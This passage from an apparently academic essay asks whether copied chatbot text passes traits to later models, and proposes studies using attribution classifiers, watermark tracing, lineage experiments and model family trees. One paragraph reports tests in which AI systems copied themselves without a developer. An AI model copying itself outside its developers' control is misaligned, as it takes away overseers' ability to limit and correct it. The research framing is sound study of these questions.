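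Developers can also make large changes all at once, or take an idea from a competitor. Boudry and Friederich argue that this tangles the lines of descent and weakens the comparison with natural selection.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes that nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. A gene, by contrast, becomes more or less common according to its effects. Boudry's argument applies only partly to quotable replies. If people post a reply and a later model learns from it, the reply's traits become more common because of their effects on readers. But those traits spread through the text, and the model that wrote it may already have been retired.

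*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Corpus feedback has elements of both. People copy text without a common plan, as in an ecosystem, but developers decide how much of it to use and which models to train on it.

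Breeders can control reproduction without controlling every trait. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts there is some risk, but replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This implies that in corpus feedback, a habit is more likely to persist if it is common enough for readers to copy and harmless enough for developers to overlook.

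If models could copy themselves without a developer, traits that led to more copies could spread directly within a line. Müller and colleagues cite recent papers in which AI systems did copy themselves this way in tests, although they say this is not yet a result of evolution. Such copying would differ from training on text that people had shared, because the copies would inherit the model's weights.

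### Too few lines and too few generations

Even if copied text did help some model lines last longer, it would be very hard to tell this from luck, because there are billions of texts but only a few major developers. Vu and colleagues list four main generations each for Llama and GPT, and three for Microsoft's Phi models.

Suppose five of ten model lines have a certain quotable trait, and over several years three lines close, all of them without the trait. This would not be strong evidence that the trait helps lines survive. Even if the closures had nothing to do with the trait, there would be a 1 in 12 chance of this result, since ten of the 120 possible groups of three lines contain none with the trait.

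The problem gets worse if researchers look at many traits. With 20 unrelated traits, each present in half the lines, the chance that at least one would show the same perfect pattern by luck is about 82%. The lines are also not independent, because they share training text and research methods. The richest company's models would tend to survive because of its money, and their traits would survive with them.

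Selection may still act on so few lines, but it would have little time to build up an effect. In the example where each developer takes 20% of its training data from its own previous model, a 30-point difference between lines falls below a tenth of a point after four generations. Boudry thinks natural selection could in principle give AI systems drives of their own, but only after millions of rounds of reproduction.

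Open-weight models are a much larger population and a better place to look for selection among models. Researchers could count the modified versions of each model and check whether versions of popular models also become popular. They would need to control for size, cost and ability, the usual reasons for choosing a model. To learn much about corpus feedback, they would also need to separate the traits a model inherited with its parent's weights from those it learned from web text.

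## What evidence could settle the question?

Four kinds of study could settle most of the question, each testing a different part of the path from a chatbot's reply to a later model. Researchers could count how often people copy matched texts, trace marked text into a trained model, train competing lines of small models, and compare models released before and after a trait spread online.

### Counting copies of matched texts

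To test the copying claim, researchers would put the same questions to several models and have each model write two versions of every answer, one with the trait, such as a closing aphorism, and one without it. They would post the versions at random across similar web pages, using equal numbers from each model so that no model's text was copied more simply because there was more of it. They would then count the copies of each text, including quotations inside new articles, since deduplication removes most full reposts from training data.

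The copying claim would gain support if people copied the versions with the trait more often, whichever model wrote them. It would lose support if people copied both versions equally often in a study large enough to detect a copying advantage of 1.2. If people copied one model's answers more often whether or not they had the trait, the cause would be something else about that model.

Such a study has to be large because people copy so little of what they read. If people copied 1% of ordinary answers and 1.2% of answers with the trait, researchers would need about 43,000 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 10% and 12%, they would need about 3,800 of each. These figures apply only to comparing whether answers were copied at all. Comparing the average number of copies is harder, because one viral post can be copied more than thousands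 of others combined.

The main confound is what readers know about the source. They may share an answer because a famous chatbot wrote it, or ignore it because it was written by AI, and hiding the source would deceive them. Researchers could label every answer as AI-written and name the model on a random half, which would also show how much naming the model affects sharing.

### Attributing text to a model

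In that experiment, the researchers know which model wrote each answer. To study copies already on the web, they would have to work it out from the text.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chatbots. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice provides much of the signal, since accuracy was still 88.9% with the words shuffled. Accuracy was 91.4% for replies that another model had paraphrased, and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. These results are encouraging for anyone trying to trace chatbot text that a blogger has reworded, but the team trained a separate classifier for each kind of rewriting.

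Models from one family are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. New versions are also a problem. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested them on the newer ones.

| Test texts | Classifier of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
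|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of writing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of writing | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions, same kinds of writing | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Newer versions, new kinds of writing | 65.3% | 74.3% |

ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues developed, adapts a language model separately to each family's writing and attributes a text to the family whose adapted model predicts it best.

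General-purpose chatbots can now identify the company behind some model-written texts without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list of candidates. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35.1% of texts from the other eight. It named the exact model for 10.7% of all the texts, and for one of the 1,792 written by models released in 2026.

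Researchers can usually identify the company behind a full-length text from one of the three largest developers, but not the model version. A short quotation would be harder to attribute. Sun and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy improved with text length up to about 256 tokens.

The errors are also biased. Fable 5.2 and two other chatbots attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Counting copies this way would credit Claude with text that other models wrote. Suppose people copied lines A and B equally often, but the detector assigned a tenth of B's copies to A and none of A's to B. A would appear to have 110 copies for every 90 of B's, so it would wrongly seem to be copied 1.22 times as often.

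### Following marked text into a trained model

Researchers could test whether copying gives a text more influence on a later model by training two otherwise identical models on different versions of an open corpus. They would add the texts from the copying experiment to both versions, using the number of copies people actually made of each text in one and dividing the same total equally among the texts in the other. They would then record how many copies of each text passed every filter, how strong a trace each text left in the model, and how often each model showed the trait.

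The inheritance claim would gain support if much-copied texts left stronger traces and the model trained on the real copies showed those texts' traits more often. It would lose support if deduplication evened out the number of copies, or if the two models behaved alike.

A watermark can serve as the mark. Before choosing each token, the chatbot uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to select a random quarter of its vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and makes them more likely. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green. Marked text has a higher share, which anyone with the key can check.

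A model trained on marked text picks up some of this bias. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had one Llama model write 100,000 marked pairs of instructions and answers. They mixed these with unmarked pairs in various proportions and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture. They then fed marked text into each fine-tuned model and checked whether each next token it predicted was green.

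When 5% of the training text was marked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model that had never seen the watermark would give a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests. The test worked even with marked text that was not in the training data. Without access to the model's weights, the team needed about 10% marked text, or 1% if they knew which texts the model might have trained on.

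Further training weakens the trace but does not always remove it. After a second round of fine-tuning on human text, the typical p-value in Sander and colleagues' test rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports a rise from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶ after training on 2.94 million unmarked samples. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. These results are compatible, because a bias too faint to notice in a model's replies can still be detected over hundreds of thousands of predictions.

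A watermark test can give a false alarm in two ways. Sander and colleagues found that repeated token combinations could produce p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen a watermark, so they scored each combination only once and ignored those already in the prompt. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that the method must apply the watermark token by token. Otherwise, a model that was never trained on watermarked text but writes like the watermarked model may also predict too many green tokens.

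Scale is a bigger obstacle. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the strength of the watermark, the marked text's share of the training tokens and the size of the model among the factors that affect detection. A 5% share was about 700,000 tokens in Sander and colleagues' experiment, but would be 300 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Researchers would therefore have to use small corpora in which the marked text is less rare.

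Watermarks also depend on the exact wording, so a paraphrase breaks up the token combinations. A single sentence is too short to identify. The apology line from the first section, for example, has about ten tokens to score. Even if six were green, an unmarked sentence would have at least that many about 2% of the time.

An invented fact could survive paraphrasing. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes adding 200-word documents about an imaginary "Heritage Pie" to the training data of small models. Each model had 160 million parameters and trained on 100 million tokens in about two GPU hours, so a university could afford hundreds of such runs.

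*OLMoTrace* works in the opposite direction, from a model's output back to its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. They sorted every passage in the data alphabetically, so a program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For an average reply, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. It shows the longest and most unusual exact matches, along with the documents that contain them.

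Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The model may have learned the phrase elsewhere or put it together itself. Exact matching also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because every new name interrupted the match. A blogger who changes a few words in copied text would cause the same problem.

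The main confound in this study is that the trait may have come from other text in the corpus. A watermark can show that a model learned from the marked text, but not that the trait came from there. The researchers therefore need a second model trained on the same texts in different proportions.

### Competing lines of small models

Testing the lineage claim requires training several generations of models, which is practical only with small ones. Researchers could start two lines of models, one that shows a trait in 30% of its outputs and one that shows it in 10%. In half the runs, they would copy outputs into the next corpus at random. In the other half, they would copy outputs with the trait 1.5 times as often as those without it. They would also vary whether each line trains on a corpus of only its own text or both contribute equally to a shared one.

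If the models reproduced their training text exactly and there was no reference data, the trait's share in the two lines after five generations would be:

| | Random copying | Trait copied 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Private corpora | 30% and 10% | 76% and 46% |
| Shared corpus | 20% and 20% | 65% and 65% |

Results from real models will differ from these figures, so each condition needs many repeats. If the trait rose mainly where copying depended on it, that would support selection through copying. If it changed just as much under random copying, the cause would be how the models learn.

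The shared corpus matters most for testing the lineage claim. Lasting differences between the lines when they share a corpus would support the claim, and rapid convergence would count against it. In some runs, the researchers could include each line's name in its text to test whether a model learns more from text about itself.

The main confound is that traits come with other features. If outputs with the trait are longer, for example, they will fill more of the corpus even when the researchers copy equal numbers of texts. Outputs with and without the trait should therefore match in length and quality. Each generation should also start from the same base model, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

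Several 2026 studies already cover parts of this design. Roe and colleagues followed seeded traits over many generations, Guo and colleagues compared selected passages with random ones, and Vu, Reeves and Wenger compared shared with separate data. An experiment that combined these features and made copying depend on the trait would go only modestly beyond this work.

A study should also look inside the models, because replies alone can understate what a model has inherited. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three lines of models in which a fondness for owls passed through number sequences for ten generations. The share of replies that expressed it fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. The trait's level in the models' internal activity, measured with a probe, fell much less, by 11% to 18% of the original model's level.

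### Released models before and after a trait spread

Researchers could compare a developer's successive models from before and after a trait became common online, since experiments on small models cannot show what has happened in the models people use. Base models are best for this, because post-training can hide a trait or create one. The researchers would give each model the beginnings of neutral passages and measure how often the trait appeared in its continuations. As a control, they would also measure similar traits that had not spread.

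The inheritance claim would gain support if the trait became more common only in models whose training data included the period when it spread, if this happened at several developers, and if the control traits stayed the same. The claim would lose support if base models showed no rise, or if the rise began before the copied text existed. A rise that appeared only in finished assistants would point to post-training as the cause.

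Vocabulary is a better trait to test than formatting, because formatting habits seem to come mainly from post-training. When Sun and colleagues showed a classifier only formatting, such as bold text and bullet points, it identified the model behind 77.7% of replies from four finished models. For base models it managed 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Given only shuffled words, it identified 68.3% of the base models' texts.

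The main confound is that other things also change between two models. The developer may have added synthetic data with the same trait, and human writers may have adopted it too. If "delve" became more common in a base model, researchers could not easily tell whether the model had learned it from chatbot text or from people who had picked up the word. A trait that nobody would invent independently is much easier to interpret, which is why "Jones Foods", the fictional company in Anthropic's transcripts, was useful evidence.

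### Family trees and common causes

When two models share a trait, one may have inherited it from the other, or both may have got it from a common source. Biologists face the same problem with species, and researchers have used methods from biology to draw family trees of models.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat the beginning of a passage as a gene and its possible continuations as variants of that gene. They recommend 128 beginnings, taken from mathematics or code, with 32 continuations of each from every model. The similarity of two models is

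*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the frequencies with which the two models produce a given continuation, and the sums cover all continuations of all the beginnings. The distance between the models is −log *S*. If one model continues a passage with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, while another uses each half the time, *S* is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. A standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

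With mathematical passages, the method exactly recovered the known tree of five models derived from Mistral 7B. With code, it got the branches right but the root wrong. Yax and colleagues then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, which it mostly grouped into their known families. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports that a later method "generally" recovers known history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. These results are encouraging, but they don't provide an error rate like those for attributing texts.

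The comparison with species also has limits. Biologists build their trees assuming that the common ancestors are extinct, but Mistral 7B is still available and appears in the larger tree beside its own descendants. A tree also gives each model a single line of descent, but a model can learn from text written by models from many lines. Models can also be close together in a tree because they trained on similar data. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up near each other, and each had trained on its own version of Common Crawl.

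Resemblance is more informative when researchers already suspect a particular source. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six models that other developers had openly trained on outputs from GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it identified the right source for all six. But ATLAS could choose only among those three families. It matched 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts with Claude. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2, which could name any company, correctly attributed 77% of the same model's texts to Moonshot. A model can evidently resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still have its own style.

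Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without GPT-4o's replies, then asked it which other model those replies resembled. It chose Microsoft's Phi-4 for 55.9% of them, even though GPT-4o was released before Phi-4.

There are several common causes to rule out:

- **Similar human data.** Most developers use Common Crawl, so they will all pick up an expression that becomes fashionable among human writers.
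- **The same purchased or synthetic data.** Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% otherwise, although neither had learned from the other.
- **Similar preference training.** If two companies' raters both reward a confident tone, both assistants may adopt it without sharing any text.

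A developer can also collect a rival's replies directly. Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has accused several companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, of training on Claude's outputs in this way, which would explain why detectors identify these companies' newest models as Claude. Those models would then have inherited Claude's traits, but not because readers had copied its outputs.

Comparing base models with finished ones helps separate these causes. If two companies' assistants share a trait that neither base model shows, preference training or other post-training data is the likely source. If both base models had the trait before chatbot text became common, it probably came from human writing. If both acquired it later, only the developers' records can show whether it came from the public web or from data the developers bought or generated.

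### What outsiders can test

Developers' records would help with every study except the one on small models.

| Study | What outsiders can do | What they would need from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of matched texts | Post texts and count the copies | Replies that users saw but did not post |
| Marked text | Train small models on open corpora | How often a leading model trained on each text |
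| Competing lines | Run the whole experiment | Nothing |
| Released models | Test base models with open weights | Closed base models and lists of bought and synthetic data |

The copying experiment leaves out users' decisions about which replies to post. A developer could study those decisions by comparing conversations that users share through a public link with similar ones they don't. This comparison would miss replies that users share as screenshots or pasted text.

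A developer could also test inheritance more directly than any outsider could. It could train two medium-sized models on its real corpus, replacing the suspected chatbot text in one of them with the same amount of other text. To separate the effect of readers' choices from the effect of chatbot text in general, it could train a third model with a random sample of chatbot text in place of the pieces people had chosen to copy.
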